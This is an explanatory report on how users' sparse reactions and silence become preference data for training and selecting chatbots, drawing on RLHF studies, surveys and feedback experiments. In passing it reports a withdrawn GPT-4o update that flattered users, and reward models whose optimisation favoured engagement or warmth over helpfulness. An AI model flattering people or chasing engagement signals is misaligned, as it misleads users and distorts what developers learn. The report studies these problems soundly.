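# Whose corrections shape preference data when most users never push back

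## How people's reactions become training data

Preference data are records of which answers people preferred, approved or rejected. Chatbot companies use them to train their language models and to decide which version to release. Some of the records come from raters, people a company pays or invites to judge answers. Others come from users, who press a thumbs-up button, write that an answer is wrong, rephrase their question, or just leave. Most users say nothing about most answers, so the recorded reactions come from a minority. How developers treat the missing reactions affects what the model learns.

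### From one preference to a trained model

A language model starts as a program that continues text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train several openly released chat models, gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Developers first train such a model on sample questions with good answers, which teaches it to respond like an assistant. This doesn't settle which of two decent answers is better, and nobody can write down a formula for that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the formula from people's choices.

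In an example from the same book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A sympathises, calls the panic a normal reaction, and suggests one quick practice run and then some rest. Answer B tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A person reads both and prefers A. The data then includes the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but usually not the person's reasons.

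Developers then train a reward model on many thousands of such choices. It is usually a language model too, altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward, where it would otherwise output text. The standard way to connect rewards with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the sympathetic answer (A) 1.5 and the blunt one (B) 0.5. The difference is 1, which gives a probability of about 73% that a person will prefer A. Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person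 chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes much harder to raise B's score relative to A's.

Only the gap between the scores matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good, and both can be wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the less bad of the two.

In the last step, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human reads these answers. The reward model stands in for the people whose choices it was trained on, including on prompts that none of them saw.

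A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's reactions, and optimizing too hard for its scores can backfire. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built fifteen successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. When the team compared version 12 with its predecessor on prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But people who used the new version at all used it 2.9% less. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

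### Who or what does the judging

In the standard method, raters compare two answers side by side. They may also score answers on a scale or rewrite the bad ones. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. In return, the developer gets a judgment on every pair it sends out and chooses the question raters answer. Nie and colleagues asked raters which answer was more engaging, which is a different question from which was more accurate. Whom companies hire and what instructions they give also affect the result.

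Users give developers two kinds of unpaid feedback. Explicit feedback is a reaction meant to rate an answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two answers shown together, or a written note about what went wrong. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction that developers infer from ordinary use. If someone repeats a question, the first answer probably failed, and if someone copies an answer into a document, it probably helped, but either inference can be wrong.

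The line between implicit and explicit feedback is a little blurry in the literature. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that Meta AI chatbot users can attach to an answer. They call this an implicit signal, but a user has to press and hold the message and then pick the heart, which looks like a deliberate rating and so fits better under explicit feedback.

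Search engines and recommendation systems have learned from implicit feedback for years, mostly from clicks. This is harder for chatbots because their users usually have nothing to click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) gives this as a main reason language model developers have made little use of implicit feedback, and tries mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes for clicks. Meta's character team used a cruder signal, whether the user wrote again within ten minutes.

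The remaining judge is another AI. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then goes on as it would with human choices. Lambert estimates the cost at less than a cent per judgment. His rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. A mistake that the AI grader makes every time won't average out. The grader judges every answer, so there are no gaps in the data, but its judgments depend on the model and whoever wrote the principles, with no input from the user who had the conversation.

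Real systems combine these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on a set of weighted reward signals, which measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the reward models for helpfulness and safety were trained on expert raters' judgments and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The one that predicted hearts was trained on users' reactions and had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. Raters' preferences were also the main signal for Meta's character product, because the team found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. So in the cases that companies have documented, users' reactions influence the model less than raters' judgments do.

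It is hard to know whether that holds across the industry. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Twelve of the index's hundred yes-or-no criteria concern how a company acquires its data, including which of its products supply usage data and what instructions it gives to the people who create new data. The companies met 31% of these on average. IBM met all of them, Google 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI none. These criteria cover all kinds of training data, so they are only indirect evidence about preference data, but a company that won't name its main sources of usage data is unlikely to publish the weight it gives to a thumbs-down. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick had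 already complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that outsiders could examine finished chatbots but almost never the reward models behind them.

### Reactions also pick the winner

Training produces several candidate models, and companies decide which one to release partly by looking at users' reactions. They usually run an A/B test, giving a new model to a random group of users, leaving another group on the old one, and comparing how the two groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. Partly because of good A/B test results, it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users.

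So a company can keep thumbs data out of training and still use it to choose which model to release. It can also use a reward model to choose between versions before a live test. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot with their heart predictor and compared the scores with the hearts that users later gave. The correlation was 0.95, high enough that they proposed blocking any release that scores poorly on the predictor, alongside separate checks on helpfulness and factual accuracy.

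The choice of measure determines which users count in these tests. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version to 10% of traffic for one week and used two measures. "Breadth" is the average share of the test period's intervals in which a user engaged with the product. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Someone who never engages that week counts as zero in breadth and is left out of depth. A new version that drove away users who engaged only a little, and changed nothing else, would therefore score better on depth, which is a good reason to report both.

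### What gets lost on the way

A user's opinion of an answer must pass through several filters to become a row in a training set, and each filter lets some people and some answers through more easily than others.

The first is who uses the product. People who chat with characters on Instagram are not representative of the public, or even of people who use chatbots at work.

Then the user has to notice a fault. The panicking presenter knows at once whether the answer was comforting, but someone who asks about a tax rule may not know that the answer is out of date, and may thank the chatbot for it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users as it works, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

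Users don't always react to what they notice. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs ratings. Hearts are rarer still, and Han and colleagues found them on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The hearts cluster in companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. Users seldom give hearts even to appropriate refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized those refusals. Removing some of the examples that caused this barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

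The system logs even less of users' reactions. A thumbs-down without a comment doesn't show what was wrong. The ten-minute rule at Meta's character product doesn't distinguish a user who comes back after 15 minutes from one who gave up in disgust. If a user doubts an answer and looks it up in a book, the system doesn't record the doubt.

Finally, developers discard most of the log. Nie and colleagues, who describe this stage in unusual detail, remove conversations that fail safety and privacy checks, prune very similar prompts, limit each character to 3% of the sample, and reserve at least 10% for opening exchanges. They also favour prompts that the model understood and answered well, reasoning that these give a clearer signal. That could leave fewer conversations in which the model misread someone, though for the reinforcement learning step the team picks prompts whose answers score badly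 or unevenly.

The losses at each step multiply, so if 30% of users notice a certain mistake and 3% of those press a button to report it, fewer than one in a hundred users who received the mistake report it. (The figures are made up, but the second is in the range of the thumbs estimate.) The same mistake might draw several times as many reports from an audience of specialists, even though it is no worse.

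Everyone else is silent. Silence here means the absence of any recorded reaction to an answer, whatever the user thought of it, and it covers delight, indifference, unnoticed error and quiet exasperation alike. A rater's comparison seldom raises the problem, because the rater's job is to give a verdict. A data set of users' reactions consists mostly of silence, and developers can treat it in three ways:

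- Silence as approval: an answer that nobody objected to counts as a good one, which makes uncritical users look satisfied.
- Silence as non-approval: an answer without a positive reaction counts as one that failed to earn it, as when Han and colleagues labelled every answer with a heart 1 and every other answer 0.
- Silence dropped: answers without a clear reaction stay out of the data, in line with the advice in *Learning through Discernment* to abstain rather than guess, and the few people who do react then speak for everyone.

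A single developer can interpret a user's silence in more than one way. Nie and colleagues trained one model to predict a thumbs-up and another to predict a thumbs-down, and in both they coded the absence of the reaction as 0. A user who pressed nothing is therefore treated as someone the answer failed to please in the first model's training data, and as someone with no complaint in the second's.

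## How often users object, and which users do

How many users in a company's logs never object, and which users they are, depends first on who uses chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. About half of adults (51%) never use a chatbot, including 77% of those aged 65 and over and 34% of those under 30. Chatbot use is also higher among upper-income adults (66%) than lower-income adults (41%).

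People who use chatbots differ in how often they use them. About a quarter of adults use one every day, and 4% do so almost constantly. A near-constant user can add dozens of conversations to a week's log, while an occasional user adds one. Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men use them daily, compared with 20% of women. Men therefore probably account for more than their share of the conversations.

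Some of the half who don't use chatbots might have been good critics. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), a companion piece by the same researchers, lists non-users' reasons. Lack of interest was the most common, at 83%, but 76% didn't trust chatbots to be accurate, and 45% called this a major reason. This suggests only that some of the people most inclined to doubt an answer never receive one, because the survey asked this question only of non-users, and plenty of users may be just as distrustful.

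### Refinement is common and pushback is rarer

For people who do use chatbots, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) has figures on what they do once an answer arrives. AI fluency means skill in working with a chatbot, judged from behaviour such as refining requests and checking answers. The company's researchers took 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026, and had a language model mark each of eleven such behaviours as present or absent. (A footnote dates the week to January 2025, but the main text gives 2026 twice.)

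In 85.7% of the conversations, the user refined the work by building on earlier exchanges rather than accepting the first response. Refinement differs from pushback, which is a message that disputes an answer, questions its reasoning or says that it is wrong. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a cover letter, then a warmer one, then one for a different employer, has refined the letter three times and may have liked every draft. A developer who counts refinements as complaints will therefore find fault with good answers. But some users keep asking because the chatbot keeps getting it wrong, and counting refinements as approval would miss them.

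The behaviours closest to pushback are much less common. Anthropic found that users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations with refinement and 3.2% of those without. They identified missing context in 22.8% and 5.7%. Weighting by the size of the two groups (8,424 and 1,406 conversations), users questioned reasoning in about 16% of the whole sample and identified missing context in about 20%. By the same calculation, they clarified their goal in about half the conversations, so people steer Claude far more often than they challenge it. Even 16% may overestimate pushback, since a user who asks for the rationale behind an answer might just be curious.

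Users challenged Claude even less when it produced a document, code or an interactive tool, which it did in 12.3% of the conversations. They gave more direction in these conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Relative to the base rates above, the drop was about a quarter for missing context and about a fifth for reasoning.

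Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may stop examining polished work because it looks finished. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface. Or users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. In that last case, users are as critical as ever and look complacent only because the log doesn't record their checks. The data can't show which explanation is right.

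The sample also leaves out the quietest conversations. The researchers kept only chats with several exchanges, and screened out greetings, test messages and pure chitchat. A user who reads one answer and leaves has no chance to refine or dispute anything, so excluding such chats raises every percentage. In WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, 63% of a sample of 100,000 consisted of a single request and its answer. If that were also true of Claude, the 16% would shrink to about 6% of all conversations, and the 85.7% to about 32%. (This is a rough calculation, since the two collections come from different products and different years.)

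The results were consistent across days of the week and six languages, which is reassuring about the measurement but doesn't show that Claude's users are typical. In the Pew survey, at most about one in ten US adults used Claude, and Anthropic expects its sample to lean towards early adopters who are already comfortable with AI.

### Failures that nobody mentions

A low rate of objection would not be a problem if users had little to object to. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to find out how often users stay quiet when something has gone wrong. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

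Reading that many conversations by hand wasn't feasible, so AI models did it in two stages. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each tagged the conversations with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a frustrated message from the user. Opus then read a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure. If there had, it chose one of three labels:

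- Visible: the user reacted, for instance by correcting the chatbot, expressing frustration or repeating the request.
- Invisible: the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.
- Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and let others pass.

Opus found a failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. So users visibly reacted to a failure in about 13% of all the conversations, while about 49% contained a failure that drew no reaction.

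Three kinds of invisible failure were each more common than all the visible failures combined. In what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user leaves with the request unresolved. In the silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't quite ask. In the confidence trap, the chatbot states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

A conversation's subject affects which failures surface. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a crash reveals the mistake and many users are experts. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. A company that relied on complaints to find its chatbot's weaknesses would therefore hear more about broken code than about stories that missed the point.

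The 79% includes single-turn chats, where any failure is automatically invisible because the user never writes again after the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at chats with more than one user message, the invisible share fell to 50%. That lower figure is a better estimate of how often people who continue a chat keep quiet about a failure, but the 79% better indicates how much a company would miss if it relied on complaints.

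A similar problem affects Potts and Sudhof's check on newer models. They took 2,000 single-turn requests from WildChat and had four newer models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. They add that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, and conclude that the pattern isn't an artefact of old models. But no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The rerun is good evidence that failures have become much rarer, but it doesn't test whether people now notice them.

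It's also unclear how far to trust the AI annotators. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between Opus and GPT-5.4 with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. When both models judged failure from the conversations themselves, kappa was 0.62. When both worked from the report of tags, it rose to 0.84, which is why the researchers chose this method. But two models that read the same summary will tend to agree even where the summary is wrong. Agreement was lower on the tags themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors. The researchers read some conversations to define their categories, but the agreement figures compare one AI with another, so they can't rule out mistakes that both make.

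The walkaway is the most common category and also the weakest. Potts and Sudhof admit that it is the hardest to identify, because the user gives no explicit sign of it. Every conversation ends with the user not writing again, even when the answer was perfect, so the annotator has to guess whether the user got what they came for. Working from the conversations, the two models agreed on this label 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. The list of tags also includes one for a user who abandons the thread, so leaving can itself count as evidence of failure.

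If half of the failures labelled invisible weren't failures at all, the other half would still make up about 65% of the remaining failures in the full sample, but only about a third in the multi-turn chats. So the claim that complaints reveal a minority of failures looks fairly robust for chatbot use as a whole, but much less so for longer conversations.

### Fluent users object more

Visible failures also come disproportionately from one kind of user. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month, from May 2023 to July 2025, from a larger release of WildChat. They labelled failures as before and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. They excluded two odd clusters, one based on a viral recipe for writing image prompts and one that seems to come from a bot in a gaming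 group, which left 20,969 conversations.

Users at the highest level ran into failures in 64% of their conversations, and those at the lowest level in 24%. Of the most fluent users' failures, 59% were visible and 22% invisible. For the least fluent users, 12% were visible and 86% invisible. Multiplying these percentages shows what a company's logs would contain:

| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
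|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24 | 64 |
| Visible: the user reacted | 3 | 38 |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems | under 1 | 12 |
| Invisible: no overt reaction | 21 | 14 |

Conversations with the most fluent users contain about thirteen times as many visible failures as those with the least fluent users, who have more invisible ones. Someone who judged the chatbot by complaints would conclude that it works almost flawlessly for the least fluent users. But highly fluent conversations are rare in WildChat, which limits their share of all complaints.

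Fluent users fail more often partly because they attempt more complex tasks. Their conversations averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of task complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. Potts and Sudhof therefore fitted a regression to the 6,917 conversations with a failure, controlling for the length of the chat, the complexity of the task, the subject and the number of fluent behaviours. Each step up the fluency scale still roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible. Longer chats raised those odds and harder tasks lowered them. In a second regression, on all the conversations, each step also raised the odds of success, but only by about 12%.

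The regressions don't remove a circularity in the fluency ratings. The annotator rated fluency from what the user did in the same conversation, and the behaviours it looked for included refining the work and critically assessing the answers. Passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low fluency. A user who objects to a bad answer therefore looks more fluent and also makes the failure visible. Some of the association between fluency and visible failures would appear even if objecting had nothing to do with any lasting skill.

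Each rating also applies to a single conversation, although Potts and Sudhof write about users. The same person could be rated highly fluent while debugging a program and minimally fluent while asking for a recipe. A better test would measure people's skill separately, say from earlier conversations, and then record who objects to the same faulty answer.

The 6,917 failures are 33% of the 20,969 conversations, about half the 63% rate in the earlier study, which used the same labelling method. Newer models and the removal of image-prompt chats, where the chatbot's output often didn't match the instructions, probably explain some of the drop. The 63% figure shouldn't be treated as a general failure rate for chatbots.

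### Why users stay silent

A log can't show why a user said nothing. They might not have noticed the mistake, might not have cared, might have thought complaining wouldn't help, or might have left. Researchers need experiments and interviews to tell these reasons apart.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 participants six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a web search or open any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

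Most participants consulted a source other than an AI either for every question (82 people) or for none (63). Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether participants checked it. This makes sense, because people who need to ask a question can't easily tell when the answer is wrong.

Trust in chatbots did predict whether participants checked. In the researchers' model, each standard deviation of extra trust cut the odds of consulting an ordinary website to about a fifteenth. They measured trust after the task, so a participant's experience during it may have affected the score. One participant explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". A person like this stays silent because they have no complaint to make.

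Checking also doesn't guarantee that people notice a mistake. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Roughly half of the participants, chosen at random, used a warm, enthusiastic chatbot that used many emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did, although they checked about as much.

Many participants who checked other sources never told the chatbot. About 60% never messaged it, but only 13% neither messaged it nor opened another page. So 47% looked at another source without writing anything in the chat. In an ordinary log, they would look the same as people who believed everything. This directly supports Anthropic's suggestion that users may be checking elsewhere, at least when a search button is right there.

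The experiment also bears on the fluency result. Yazan and colleagues measured chatbot literacy separately from behaviour, by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "token" and "hallucination". Literacy didn't predict whether people checked, but it did predict whether they got the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Knowledgeable people may therefore be better at judging what they find rather than more inclined to look. This doesn't refute Potts and Sudhof, because knowing the vocabulary is different from being good at using a chatbot, and looking something up is different from objecting. But it does suggest that the link between skill and pushback could be weaker if skill were measured independently of behaviour.

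Participants were also paid to answer questions, and people might check less at home. Most people who started the survey quit when asked to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on why users who do notice a problem respond as they do. It reports interviews with sixteen people, eleven who regularly used chatbots for work such as coding and research and five who had little experience with complex tasks. The sample is far too small to show how common each reason is, but it gives a good idea of the range.

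Some users didn't care enough to look closely. One interviewee only skimmed an answer's general structure, which they called a "gut check", and another copied and pasted without thinking about feedback when short of time. Others saw the flaws but found it quicker to fix the text themselves. They thought the answer was usable but not worth praising, and giving no feedback left that opinion unrecorded.

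Others had learned that objecting doesn't help. They described chatbots that apologised and then repeated the same answer, or that reworked their earlier attempts after two or three rounds of correction. One user had stopped attempting tasks that usually took seven prompts to get right. The more often corrections fail, the fewer the company will receive from dissatisfied users like these.

Four of the five inexperienced users hadn't realised they could give feedback. Several experienced users knew something was wrong but couldn't put it into words, particularly with visual work. One user held back because they were still learning from the chatbot's response. That is reasonable, but it leaves the least confident people out of the data.

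Finally, people abandon conversations that have failed. Interviewees started over, moved to a competitor's chatbot or did the job by hand. One gave up on any task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

The interface is one reason users hold back. In a second study, Sharma and colleagues had 20 people write two documents each, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with a version that let them comment on particular passages and asked them clarifying questions. With the modified version, the share of feedback messages that said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the average message grew from 242 characters to 585. The messages weren't significantly clearer, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Because the task required feedback, the study doesn't show whether better tools would get silent users to speak up.

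### Messages, conversations and people

Most of the figures above are rates per conversation. Pew counts people, and the estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs ratings is also a rate per person. Sharma and colleagues cite a per-conversation rate from a data set in which just under 4% of ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. A rate per message would usually be lower. If a user has one conversation, sends ten messages and objects in one of them, they have objected in 10% of their messages and 100% of their conversations. These rates are easy to confuse, and doing so can completely change the conclusions.

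The verification experiment shows how much participants differed, because it followed the same people through six answers. On any given question, about 55% of them consulted a source other than an AI. Over the whole task, 68% did so at least once and 41% did so every time. If each participant had decided independently at each question, with a 55% chance of checking, about two of the 199 would never have checked and five or six would always have checked. In fact, 63 never checked and 82 always did.

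Nobody in these studies counted objections per user over time, so it is unknown whether most users never push back. In the Claude data, users objected in roughly 6% of conversations. If every user objected in a random 6% of their chats, about 95% of them would have objected at least once after fifty chats, and the company would eventually hear from nearly everyone. The same 6% could also come from a small group who object constantly while everyone else stays silent, and then collecting more data would only add objections from the same people. The strong habits in the verification experiment suggest a small group, though looking up a quiz answer is different from telling a chatbot that it is wrong.

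## Ratings given with a button

A user can rate an answer with one press of a button, without writing anything, and the company doesn't have to guess whether the user was pleased. But users rate very few answers, and those who do may want different things from those who don't.

### What a press records

Pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends the company more than the rating. When someone rates an answer in Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, Google records the prompt, the response, any uploaded files, the rating, and any categories or comments the user adds. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after removing the link to the user's ID.

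A rating can also add data from people whose chats would otherwise be excluded. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on business customers' chats. Most people who use ChatGPT through an employer therefore contribute nothing. Individuals who have opted out can still add to the training data, but only by rating an answer, and the feedback then includes the whole conversation.

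It is less clear what the user is rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) tested a feedback tool with thirteen eBay users, who disagreed about whether a thumb referred to the text above it or to the whole AI feature. Some took the thumbs for a simple vote. When the researchers asked them to imagine a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some looked for a way to report it instead of using the thumbs. A count of thumbs-down ratings may therefore miss some of the worst answers.

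A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also reflects more than the quality of the answer. Someone who presses thumbs-up at the end of a long chat may be pleased with the last answer or an earlier one, or may just be in a good mood. A thumbs-up for a pancake recipe is also hard to compare with a thumbs-down for legal advice.

A "which answer do you prefer?" prompt avoids most of this, because one person compares two answers to the same question. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes two versions in ChatGPT. In May 2023, users who requested a new answer could rate it as better than the first, worse or the same. By May 2024, the interface could also show two answers together for the user to choose between. The older version reached only people who had requested another answer, presumably often because the first had disappointed them. OpenAI chooses when to show the newer prompt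 and can count how many people ignore it.

Han and colleagues tried to measure how much a company loses by having only ratings of single answers. They took a public data set in which raters had chosen between pairs of answers, and deleted one answer at random from each pair. They labelled the remaining answer 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs in the standard way. This is encouraging about thumbs as a format, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when users decide which answers to rate and leave nearly all of them unlabelled. Every answer left in the experiment had a label from a rater.

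### Who presses it

Company logs give the best evidence of how rare ratings are. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. It randomly sampled 372 developers from those who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations, and rated about 200 answers (0.6% of all answers) in 120 conversations (2% of all conversations).

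Each conversation belongs to one person, so at most about a third of the developers rated anything in those nine weeks. The true share is lower if some rated answers in several conversations. The ratings were also clustered, since 200 ratings scattered at random would have landed in well over 120 conversations. But these were regular users of an in-house tool, and the public could easily behave differently.

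In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people who had used it. Of these, 76% reported giving a thumbs rating, 63% answering the question about a regenerated response, and 29% writing a comment.

These percentages don't measure how common ratings are among users in general, because the researchers sought out people who gave them. They advertised on forums for keen users and developers, including OpenAI's. They also recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and screened candidates there by asking about their chatbot use and whether they had submitted feedback.

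Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 daily users and 20 out of 1,000 occasional users have rated an answer, which is 4% overall. If a survey recruits all 80 of these people but only one in 47 of the others, 80 of its 121 respondents, or 66%, will have rated an answer.

Comparisons between groups hold up better. In this made-up survey, 75% of the daily users have rated an answer and 49% of the occasional users, so the order is right even though both figures are far too high. (This works only if the survey favours raters equally in both groups. Recruiting on enthusiasts' forums may not do that.)

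So the more useful results are the differences within the sample. Daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs rating, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Use of the thumbs did not differ detectably by age, gender or region. But more than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and only twelve were 55 or over, so the survey was unlikely to detect a difference among older people.

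Daily users see more answers, so they may have rated more of them without being any keener on rating than others. Someone with a 0.5% chance of rating any one answer has a 22% chance of having rated at least one after fifty answers, and a 99% chance after a thousand. Either way, heavy users supply more of the ratings in the training data. Comments were filtered a second time, because users could leave one only after pressing a thumb button.

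Of the survey respondents who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The developers at Google rated something in 2% of their conversations. The products and years differ, but the gap is so wide that the survey respondents were probably either very unusual or overestimating how often they gave ratings.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked 78 people who hadn't given feedback why not. The most common reason, given by 27 people, was that they didn't know the feature existed. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and felt no need, and seven weren't sure how to do it. One was dissatisfied but thought feedback wouldn't help. Only the 17 satisfied people, or 22%, gave a reason for counting their silence as approval. The group is small and comes from the early days of ChatGPT, so the exact share means little, but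 the result is a reason not to assume that people who don't rate an answer are happy with it.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meta trained on button presses. To choose which button to learn from, the team checked how well each reaction on a new user's first day predicted whether that user would still be active in the second week. When the share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team chose hearts, which Meta calls Love reactions.

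This is fairly weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so a rise of ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. People who already like chatbots may also give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of the answers.

Next, the team built a data set of a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot's traffic. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer had a heart and 0 if it didn't. A random million would have contained about a thousand hearts, so a program could have been right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart. The team therefore raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

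At that ratio, an answer with a heart was about 111 times as likely to enter the data as one without. This solves the technical problem, but it gives more weight to the people who press hearts and doesn't add anyone else's opinion. An answer counted as a 0 if the user loved it but didn't mark it, gave it a thumbs-up, or never finished reading it.

The team then trained a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, to predict the chance of a heart. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Some of this success probably comes from the context rather than the quality of the answer. The classifier's input includes the conversation, so it can score an answer higher because the user is saying a fond goodbye, when a heart is more likely whatever the chatbot replies.

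The correlation of 0.95 between the classifier's scores and live hearts is based on only ten versions of the chatbot, but the true correlation is probably still at least 0.8. The classifier can therefore predict which version will get more hearts, though this doesn't show that users are better off with that version.

In the last step, the classifier became one of three reward models, alongside those for helpfulness and safety, each with its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the system trained it on the best one while limiting how far it could drift from the original model. For prompts from real traffic assigned to the Love reward, the system chose the best answer solely by its predicted likelihood of getting a heart, so a warm but less useful answer could win. Han and colleagues later suggest using predicted hearts to choose only among answers that already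 score well on helpfulness.

The team trained one version without the Love reward and two with it, at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, then tested all three on randomly assigned users. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
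| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. The 28% increase is much more certain and amounts to 280 more hearts per million messages.

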